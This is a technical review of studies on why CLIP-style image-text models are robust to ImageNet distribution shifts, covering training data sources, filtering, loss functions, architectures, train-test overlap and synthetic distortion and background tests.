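In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of CLIP's training data from the effects of everything else that made CLIP unusual. They needed pictures with both class labels and natural captions, so they traced part of ImageNet's training set back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 pictures, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them.

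They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the labels. Some runs used only part of the set. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training signal | Share of pictures used | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
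| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption-trained model's ImageNet accuracy falls between those in the second and third rows. By interpolation between those rows, a label-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would average about 12.0% on the four variants. The caption-trained model averages 11.7%. It scores about 2 points above the interpolated value on ObjectNet and slightly below it on the other three. Language supervision by itself therefore added no general robustness, and the caption-trained model needed about three times as many pictures as a label-trained model to reach the same ImageNet accuracy.

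These models score below 5% on sketches, though, so a modest gain in robustness would be hard to see. The dataset is also more than 800 times smaller than WIT-400M, so language might matter only at larger scale. As a partial check, Fang and colleagues started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on all 400 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not increase.

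In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures that does produce robust models. They started with a ViT-B/16 that had learned from the pictures alone using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and fine-tuned the network as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures with exactly one match. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. It used no language model and had labels for only 11% of the pictures.

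Prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms on a trained CLIP model, including templates made of random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses has the same effect. Accuracy drops on both tests and the gap between them shrinks, but the model handles the shift no better.

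To test whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues looked at SimCLRv2 and similar methods trained on ImageNet pictures without captions. These models had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture and use no contrastive loss, had somewhat more, though still far less than CLIP. The researchers leave the reason open.

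They rule out training-set size mainly by citing earlier work, in which training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Their own results are consistent with this. As they increased the training data from 30% to 100% of ImageNet-Captions, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 31.5% on ImageNet and from 8.6% to 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, following roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers.

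Changing the source of the training data can make accuracy on the ImageNet variants rise faster with compute, either because ImageNet accuracy rises faster or because each gain on ImageNet brings a larger gain on the variants.

### Mixing sources

If the source matters this much, combining several might give a model the strengths of all of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: YFCC, a sample of LAION, Conceptual Captions (pictures from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock, and WIT, a Wikipedia set unrelated to OpenAI's WIT-400M. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on each source.

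No source was best on every variant. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. All six sources produced nearly the same line on ImageNet-V2. The slopes also differed between sources on the other variants, so one source's advantage over another can change as models become more accurate.

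Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting line lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million pairs from just one source. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one to the other.

They also combined all 15 million pairs from each source. This doubled the data, yet the models stayed on nearly the same line as those trained on the half-sized mixture. This is the clearest evidence here that source matters more than size for effective robustness. Adding a weaker source doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on a variant, though, because more data can still move a model further along its line.

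Averaging the outputs of separate models had the same effect as mixing their training data. When Nguyen and colleagues gave equal weight to a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combination fell on the line of a single model trained on both datasets. Someone considering a new data source can therefore train one model on it, average its outputs with those of an existing model, and estimate the mixture's line without training on the combined data.

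These experiments are small by current standards. The largest mixture has 30 million pairs, about 1% of LAION-2B. The experiments also compare accuracies on two tests rather than fitting error to compute. They show that sources can produce different lines, but they don't show whether a source that looks good at this size would still look good with a hundred times more compute.

### Filtering

Filtering, which removes pairs from the mixture, has produced much larger gains than adding sources did. *DataComp* (2023) describes a filtering benchmark that starts with a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose which pairs to keep or bring in other data, train a CLIP model with fixed code, and test it on 38 tasks. The compute budgets span four orders of magnitude, so participants can check whether a filter still helps as training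 compute grows.

The best of the original filtered sets contains 1.4 billion pairs, about 11% of the pool. A ViT-L/14 trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which used the same training procedure and compute. A ViT-L/14 trained on about the same number of samples from LAION-2B scored 73.1%.

Moving from LAION-2B to DataComp cut ImageNet error by 23%. With the LAION exponent of 0.11, a model would need roughly ten times the compute to get the same reduction. The exact multiple depends heavily on the exponent, but matching the gain from the change of data would clearly take much more compute.

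DFN (Data Filtering Networks) goes further by using a network trained specifically to select image-text pairs. Nezhurina and colleagues list the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of ViT-L/14 models trained on several of these datasets. The last column compares each score with the baseline for ordinary ImageNet networks.

| Training set | Samples seen | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
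| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 4.5 points |
| WIT-400M | 12.8 billion | 75.5% | 69.8% | 6.3 points |
| DataComp-1.4B | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 72.1% | 4.2 points |
| MetaCLIP-2.5B | 12.8 billion | 79.2% | 72.6% | 4.8 points |
| DFN-2B | 13 billion | 81.4% | 74.6% | 4.0 points |

DataComp and DFN substantially raise accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but they don't raise effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. DFN's model is 6.9 points better than LAION's on ImageNet-V2 and 6.2 points better on ImageNet, which is close to the usual ratio of 1.1 between the two gains. OpenAI's data do raise effective robustness, giving 2.1 points more than LAION-2B on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.3 more on ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a poor guide to the other four variants, because filtering could have different effects on drawings or on ObjectNet's unusual angles, where data sources differ more.

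"Zero-shot" describes DFN's ImageNet score even more loosely than it describes OpenAI's, because the network that selected DFN's web pairs was first fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO. The CLIP model trained on those pairs never trained on ImageNet's labels directly, but the labels influenced which pictures it saw. Some of DFN's gain could come from selecting pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs, which would help most on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

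Nezhurina and colleagues compared the datasets across many levels of compute by training models on DataComp, DFN and Re-LAION, a version of LAION-2B with unsafe material removed. About 30% of the web links in DFN and Re-LAION no longer worked, which happened to leave 1.4 billion pairs in each. DataComp had the same number, so dataset size can't explain the differences.

ImageNet error fell faster with compute for models trained on DataComp than for those trained on Re-LAION, while retrieval was about equal. CLIP models trained on DataComp followed the same ImageNet trend as OpenAI's three models. Because an open dataset reproduced the trend with the same type of model, it is more plausible that OpenAI's steeper slope comes from its training data, WIT-400M, though the result doesn't identify which feature of that dataset matters.

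DFN beat both other sets on ImageNet and retrieval at every scale tested, up to about 300 million samples and 10¹¹ GFLOPs. These runs are good evidence that DFN lowers the curve, but weaker evidence that it makes the curve steeper, because the range is short and Nezhurina and colleagues publish fitted coefficients only for DataComp. All of these dataset comparisons use ImageNet and retrieval, so none measures how filtering changes the slope on the five-variant average.

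### Adding a captioning loss

Nezhurina and colleagues' most detailed comparison is between CLIP and MaMMUT, which can also write captions. MaMMUT runs each caption through its text network twice. In one pass, the network processes the whole caption and produces a vector for the contrastive loss. In the other, it predicts each word from the picture and the preceding words, and the captioning loss measures its errors. The two losses have equal weight.

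On ImageNet, CLIP is better at low compute and MaMMUT is better at high compute. Nezhurina and colleagues put the crossing between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs for all three datasets, although some of their plots place it slightly higher. Their published coefficients for DataComp give these errors:

| Training compute | CLIP error | MaMMUT error |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ GFLOPs | 42.1% | 44.8% |
| 10¹¹ GFLOPs | 29.5% | 29.5% |
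| 10¹² GFLOPs | 22.0% | 20.4% |

10¹¹ GFLOPs is enough to train a CLIP ViT-L/14 on about 600 million samples. Someone who compared the two methods only on small models would choose the wrong one for a large run.

MaMMUT's error curve is steeper than the other model's, and the two cross at 10¹¹ GFLOPs. MaMMUT has lower error only above that point. At the crossing, its error falls 17% faster with additional compute. By 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, the difference is 12%.

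Part of this steepness arises because MaMMUT's second pass through the text network adds proportionally less compute as models grow. It multiplies the compute by 2.5 for the smallest model, ViT-S/32, but by only 1.2 for ViT-L/14. The captioning loss seems to help beyond that. At 3.07 billion samples, the MaMMUT ViT-L/14 scored 78.4% and the CLIP version 76.6%, while 20% more compute would add only about half a point on CLIP's curve.

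It is less clear that MaMMUT's lead keeps growing. For ViT-H/14 at 3.07 billion samples, the fitted curves predicted a lead of 2.2 points, but the measured lead was 1.0. These models went through the data fewer than three times, so repetition is unlikely to explain the shortfall, though it might for the longer ViT-L/14 runs.

The fits from runs with a constant learning rate also show MaMMUT overtaking CLIP between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs, but they give MaMMUT a higher irreducible error. When extrapolated, the curves cross again a little below 10¹³ GFLOPs, beyond which CLIP has the lower error. The estimates of irreducible error are too uncertain to make this a serious forecast, but it shows that a model with a steeper curve over the measured range may not stay ahead.

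Nezhurina and colleagues separately fitted the average over the five variants for CLIP and MaMMUT models trained on DataComp. MaMMUT again improved faster and was more accurate at high compute. They plot these curves but publish no coefficients or crossing point. The ImageNet crossing range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ GFLOPs shouldn't be assumed to apply to robustness, because the crossing point can differ greatly between tasks. For segmentation (labelling every pixel of a picture), it was about 10⁹ GFLOPs after fine-tuning.

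The plots also don't show whether the captioning loss adds robustness beyond higher ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, the MaMMUT ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples scored 73.8%, against 72.1% for CLIP. Using the same baseline as the table above, MaMMUT's effective robustness is 4.5 points and CLIP's is 4.2. That difference is well within the margin of error for 10,000 images.

### SigLIP, CoCa and captioning alone

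Nezhurina and colleagues also trained SigLIP, CoCa and Cap models on DataComp. SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with one that classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, instead of ranking all the captions in a batch. CoCa combines contrastive and captioning losses, as MaMMUT does, but has separate components for encoding and generating text. Cap is trained only to generate captions.

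With the same training data, SigLIP's ImageNet curve was about the same as CLIP's or slightly worse. The high scores of Google's published SigLIP models therefore probably come more from their data and longer training than from the sigmoid loss. Google's SigLIP ViT-L/16 reached 80.4% on ImageNet after 40 billion samples from the private WebLI collection, while the open MaMMUT ViT-L/14 reached 80.3% after 12.8 billion samples.

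CoCa was less accurate than MaMMUT at the same compute. It might overtake CLIP at larger scales, but Nezhurina and colleagues had too few small CoCa runs to predict this confidently. Cap did worse than both CLIP and MaMMUT. Without a contrastive loss, it has no shared vectors to compare, so it classifies a picture by calculating how probable each class's caption is, which is slower and less accurate.

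The coverage of robustness in this study is narrow:

| Comparison | Training data | Tests with fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and MaMMUT | DataComp | ImageNet, retrieval, segmentation, a 35-task average, ImageNet-V2, average over the five variants |
| CLIP and MaMMUT | Re-LAION and DFN | ImageNet, retrieval |
| CLIP and SigLIP | DataComp | ImageNet |
| MaMMUT, CLIP and CoCa | DataComp | ImageNet |
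| MaMMUT, CLIP and Cap | DataComp | ImageNet |

SigLIP's loss could in principle help on the variants without helping on ImageNet, and nothing in these results would reveal it.

### Replacing the transformer

All of these models use transformers, which compare every patch of an image with every other patch. Mamba networks process their input in sequence and keep a running summary, so the compute they need grows much more slowly with image size. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP-style model with Mamba networks for both images and text. The image encoder scans the patches along four paths so that each patch can receive information from all directions.

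CLIMP and several transformer models were trained on the same 12 million image-text pairs for ten passes, or about 120 million samples. That is less than 1% of the 34 billion samples in the longest OpenCLIP runs. The image encoders in CLIMP and the transformer models all started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so their ImageNet scores and measured training compute are not comparable with those of models trained from scratch.

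CLIMP averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer. Unlike the usual robustness average, this one leaves out ObjectNet and includes ImageNet-O, a set designed for OOD detection, on which CLIMP led by 8 points. On the other four variants, CLIMP's average lead was about half a point, and the transformer was better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

The gain also depends on the text encoder. Across 28 classification datasets, the Mamba image encoder averaged 29.6% with a Mamba text encoder but only 26.1% with a transformer text encoder. The best transformer image encoder averaged 27.3% with the same transformer text encoder.

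Shabtay and colleagues argue that CLIMP's advantage comes from its architecture and should persist at larger scales, but in their own ImageNet results the advantage shrinks as the models grow. With image encoders of 22 to 30 million parameters, CLIMP scored 38.8% and the better transformer 33.2%, a lead of 5.6 points. At 87 million parameters, the scores were 43.5% and 40.7%, a lead of 2.8 points. Over this short range, CLIMP has lower error, but the transformer's error falls faster as the encoder grows.

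## Whether the variants are still out-of-distribution for web-trained models

ImageNet's training set contains very few sketches, while a web dataset such as LAION-400M contains millions. A test set of sketches that is out-of-distribution for an ImageNet network may therefore be fairly ordinary for an image-text model. The image-text model's training set may contain the test sketches themselves, very similar sketches, or many unrelated sketches in the same style.

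### Duplicate images

Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for copies of test pictures by comparing image hashes, which are short codes computed from each picture. They flagged 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch (about 2,600 pictures) and 3.80% of ImageNet-R (about 1,100). Removing the flagged pictures from the tests hardly changed accuracy.

The effect could not have been large. Suppose duplicates make up a share d of a test, and a model with overall accuracy a gets all of them right. Its accuracy on the remaining pictures is

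$$\frac{a-d}{1-d}$$

OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, so removing 5.15% of the pictures could lower its score to 46.6% at worst. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 scores about 25%.

Some of the pictures that hashing flagged were false positives, which is unsurprising for sketches because two different drawings on white paper can look alike at a coarse level. Hashing can also miss a real copy if cropping or mirroring has changed the picture's hash enough.

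Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, counted duplicates differently, treating two pictures as near duplicates if a CLIP image encoder gave them vectors less than 0.05 apart.

| Test | Near duplicates in LAION-400M | Near duplicates in ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70 (0.14%) | 1,336 (2.67%) |
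| ImageNet-V2 | 24 (0.24%) | 10 (0.10%) |
| ImageNet-R | 297 (0.99%) | 104 (0.35%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 (3.05%) | 18 (0.04%) |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 5 (0.07%) | 10 (0.13%) |

This method finds fewer duplicates than hashing does in both sets of artwork. Only ImageNet-Sketch has a larger share of its images duplicated in LAION-400M than the ordinary ImageNet test set has in ImageNet's training set.

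Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, suspected that overlap matters more than this. They used YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection, as a partial substitute for OpenAI's private training set. When they removed test pictures that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on a set of artificially restyled photographs. This is weak evidence because a test picture with close matches on Flickr is probably a typical view of its subject and easier for any model. Removing such pictures would therefore make the test harder even if CLIP had never trained on the matches. A better experiment would remove the matches from the training set and retrain the model.

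### Very similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this. They wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is. For each test picture t_i, they found the similarity of the closest picture in ImageNet's training set:

$$s_i=\max_{x\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,x)$$

For each test picture t_i, s_i is the cosine similarity between its CLIP vector and that of the closest ImageNet picture. Every LAION picture whose similarity to t_i was greater than s_i was then deleted. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a goldfish had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION picture with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 was deleted.

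They started from a version of LAION-400M with about 200 million pairs, from which they had already removed redundant pictures, and added ImageNet's training pictures with simple captions. They trained a new ViT-B/32 on each pruned set. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test pictures used for pruning | Pairs removed | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 23.3 |
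| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 59.6 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 45.1 | 23.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 59.5 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 22.7 |
| All five variants and ImageNet | 12.4 million | 58.6 | 67.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 |

Removing the 4% of training pairs closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. That is a large drop for so few images, but the model kept most of its advantage over networks trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, 30 points less than the model trained on the pruned data.

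Pruning LAION for ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A removed fewer than 300,000 pairs each time and changed accuracy on that test by less than half a point. LAION has few pictures that are unusually close to these tests. Although LAION-400M is about 300 times larger than ImageNet's training set, the closest match to most ImageNet-V2 pictures is still in ImageNet. But the closest match is in LAION-400M for 98% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures and 88% of ImageNet-R pictures. Calling ImageNet in-distribution and sketches out-of-distribution is therefore a poor description for a LAION-trained model, though it fits a network trained on ImageNet.

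The method matches the two training sets only on the closest picture. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million pictures just below the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model trained on the pruned set could therefore learn from many sketches nearly as close as the deleted ones.

In the reverse experiment from the same study, the researchers removed the pictures least like the six tests until 100 million pairs remained. A model trained on this half averaged 50.7% over the six tests, the same as one trained on all 200 million. Each model went through its data 32 times, so training on the smaller set took half the compute. A model trained on 100 million pairs chosen without reference to the tests averaged 43.7%. On these tests, selecting the right pictures therefore improved accuracy at least as much as doubling the compute would have.

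### Whole styles

In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed artwork altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. A photograph with its fine texture intact counted as natural, and a drawing with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. They then trained classifiers on these labels and kept only pictures the classifiers could sort with about 98% precision.

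By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures, or nearly 16 million, are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. About 12 million of the LAION renditions were still in the set pruned earlier for all six tests.

The classifiers also found some photographs in the artwork tests and a few renditions in the photograph tests, so the researchers made cleaned versions of both. They trained a ViT-B/32 on 57 million natural pictures and compared it with models trained on datasets of the same size that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests. The artwork average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet sets of paintings, clip art, infographics and drawings.

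| Training set of 57 million pairs | Photographs | Artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on artwork and none on photographs. The strict filter had also excluded ambiguous pictures, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements. Putting back only the clear renditions restored the lost accuracy (second row), so the missing ambiguous pictures can't be the main cause.

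The two studies are compatible, even though Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the second as a direct challenge to the first. An image-text model can recognize a particular sketch of a dog without a close match in its training data, by combining photographs of dogs with sketches of other things or less similar sketches of dogs, but it does need sketches to train on. Deleting the closest matches to all six tests cut accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 12%, while removing the whole style cut accuracy on artwork by about 55%. The sizes of the training sets and the exact tests also differ, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

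The model trained only on natural pictures scored 17.8%, while guessing would give less than 1%, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on artwork.

These results concern only two of the five variants. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models had similar effective robustness whichever LAION subset they were trained on, as expected, because the filters sort images by artistic style. An equivalent experiment for ObjectNet would remove every photograph of an object at an odd angle, which is much harder to define than a style. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet-A, whose pictures have no clear common property. The lack of equivalent experiments for these two variants is a serious gap for the scaling result,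 because they accounted for most of the rise in the five-variant average.

### Distortions meant to be rare on the web

Another way to avoid overlap is to create pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this with six artificial distortions of ImageNet photographs. Mosaic rebuilds a picture from small photographs of matching colour, Vertical Lines redraws it in short strokes, and Glitched shifts bands and colour channels sideways. Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover the picture with clutter, and Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares. Each distortion has five intensity levels, and at the hardest, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer can only guess. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

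Li and colleagues give three reasons to think LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C, the standard test with noise, blur and weather effects. They easily found pictures like ImageNet-C's in LAION. LAION-C is also further from LAION on a standard measure of distance between sets of image vectors, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Finally, models do worse on LAION-C. This last reason is close to circular, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and the distance could be large simply because the distortions are severe. Still, probably few web pictures look like the Vertical Lines images.

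Except for the two chat models, the models in this table were fine-tuned on ImageNet before the test, so these are not zero-shot scores.

| Model or observer | Earlier training | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled ImageNet-21K pictures | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's WIT-400M | 88.3% | 57.8% |
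| ViT-H/14 | LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| EVA-G | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | – | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chat model | – | 50.2% |
| Average person | – | – | 47.0% |
| Best person | – | – | 55.2% |

Larger models did much better on LAION-C. ConvNeXt-XXL, a large convolutional network, scored 12.5 points higher than its smaller relative on LAION-C but only 1 point higher on ImageNet. ViT-H/14 scored 20.9 points higher than ViT-B/32, but some of that gain probably came from its smaller patches. A ViT-B/16 with no caption training scored 10.7 points higher than the LAION-trained ViT-B/32.

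The table gives no sign that a larger web dataset helps. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 learned from 400 million pairs and matched a larger model trained on LAION-2B. (Li and colleagues' breakdown of the ViT-H/14 results by intensity disagrees with their main results on Geometric Shapes and Stickers. The breakdown would put its average at about 52%.)

The best models also beat people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. Models and people made quite different mistakes, though, so the higher scores don't mean that models recognise objects the way people do. Li and colleagues suspect that models use scraps of background visible between the stickers. EVA-G's lead over the ViT-L/14 is largest on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the two distortions that hide parts of the picture, and EVA-G was trained on a very similar task. The two chat models date from 2024, so their scores are no guide to what current ones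 can do.

Training on the distortions helped more than any increase in model size. Fine-tuning on 336,000 distorted pictures raised the ViT-H/14's accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, so the distortions had left enough information to recognize most of the pictures.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models on a wider mix of altered pictures, including geometric masks, noise and artwork. It measures the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after they are altered. On average, this share was 3.2 points lower with ten times more training pictures and 13.4 points lower with ten times more parameters. The two trends were fitted separately, and large models tend to have large training sets, so neither number isolates the effect of data or model size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G,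 was trained on a carefully selected set of pictures less than 1% the size of the training set for Google's SigLIP models, which were nearly as robust.

Scale can also make a weakness worse. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet picture and tested OpenAI's CLIP models. The last column gives the share of pictures that each model assigned to the written class.

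| CLIP image encoder | Ordinary ImageNet | With the wrong name written on the picture | Fooled by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.7% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

ResNet-50x16, a much larger version of ResNet-50, was more accurate on these pictures but also predicted the written class more often. Moving to smaller patches nearly doubled the rate of such errors for the transformers, presumably because they could read the text better. ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet labels predicted the written class 0.03% of the time. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so training on captions probably rewards reading those words.

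Wang and colleagues also found that CLIP had no clear advantage in effective robustness on ImageNet-C and similar synthetic tests, and suspected that its training data lacked pictures with these corruptions. But Li and colleagues easily found noisy and blurred pictures in LAION, and OpenAI's web data probably contain them too. If so, having a type of picture in the training set is not always enough to make a model robust to it. Robustness may also depend on how common the pictures are, or whether their captions name the object.

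### Misleading backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests whether models recognise an animal or its usual surroundings. It contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes. *SwordBench* (2026) describes two parts, one showing the animals in their typical habitat and the other showing them against unusual backgrounds, such as a polar bear on grass.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the first part and 46.6% of the second. They doubt that backgrounds explain the difference, partly because the split between the two parts depends on CLIP's accuracy. The parts also differ in other ways, such as the poses in which the flamingos tend to stand.

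To find the cause of each error, they grouped each picture's patches into regions with similar vectors. They then hid one region at a time from the part of the network that produces the final image vector, and measured how much the match with the predicted class name weakened. If the match weakened most when they hid regions outside the object, they counted the error as caused by the background.

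Backgrounds caused only 6.2% of errors in the first part and 7.3% in the second. These errors affected 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures, so they account for about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference. Confusion between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, was much more common. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning? (2025)* also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain the differences in CounterAnimal accuracy.

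However, a tenth is probably too low. Snow may help a model recognise a polar bear in the first part. If the model then fails on grass because the snow is missing, the bear could still be the important region, in which case the method would not count the error as background-driven.

Some evidence suggests that model size helps with misleading cues. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling images that show a class from images that only contain something associated with it.

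Agarwal and colleagues built a test called COVAR to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the objects' size, viewpoint, rotation and position, for a total of 396,000 pictures. The next table shows accuracy and errors attributed to backgrounds, both as a share of all pictures, for new backgrounds alone and for new backgrounds with changes in object size. The error columns are calculated from Agarwal and colleagues' accuracies and the shares of errors they attribute to backgrounds.

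| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors | Accuracy, changed size | Background errors, changed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | WIT-400M | 47.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | WIT-400M | 52.2% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT-400M | 56.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 6.5% | 31.0% | 23.3% |
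| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 62.2% | 5.9% | 32.6% | 20.4% |

Larger models were more accurate on new backgrounds, but they made background-driven errors just as often. Among OpenAI's models, the total error rate fell from 52.1% to 43.5%, while background-driven errors stayed between 7.3% and 7.5% of pictures, so the improvement came from fewer errors of other kinds. When the objects also changed size, background-driven errors were far more common, but they became rarer in larger models.

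Gains from scale were smaller on COVAR than on the five variants. Average accuracy over all of COVAR's changes rose from 49.8% with ViT-L/14 to 52.5% with ViT-G/14, both trained on LAION-2B. The average over the five variants rose nearly three times as much.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data reduce reliance on backgrounds, but the evidence is mixed. DataComp's ViT-L/14 made fewer background-driven errors than LAION's, but DataComp's ViT-B/32 made such errors on 10.4% of pictures with new backgrounds, compared with 7.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. COVAR's pictures are also partly synthetic. The editing model may alter the object along with its surroundings, and a generated background, such as a kitchen, can contain other objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

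### Wider coverage or better generalisation

A rising robustness curve has two possible explanations. The training data may include the kinds of picture found in the variants, so more training teaches the model more about familiar material. Or the model may be getting better at recognising objects in kinds of picture that are absent from its training data.

Coverage alone can't explain the whole curve. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 processed the same number of samples from the same dataset, so the larger model had no extra sketches to learn from, yet it was far more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. Coverage can explain this gap only if larger models also learn more from the same sketches. That is plausible, since sketches are a small part of the data and a small network may have little capacity left for them.

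The style experiment is the best evidence for coverage, because the researchers changed the training data and held everything else nearly constant, but it also contains evidence for generalisation. They repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pairs. At every size, the model trained only on natural pictures was about 40% as accurate as the ordinary LAION model on most of the cleaned artwork tests. If that ratio stays constant while the ordinary model improves, the model trained on natural pictures must be improving on artwork too.

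However, the model trained without artwork improves much more slowly when measured by error. Suppose that 14 times more data and compute raise the ordinary model's accuracy on artwork from 20% to 40%. If the other model's accuracy is always 0.4 times as high, it rises from 8% to 16%. The ordinary model's error then falls by 25% and the other model's by only 9%, which corresponds to scaling exponents of about 0.11 and 0.03. These accuracies are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern. By this reasoning, most of the slope on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depends on having artwork in the training data.

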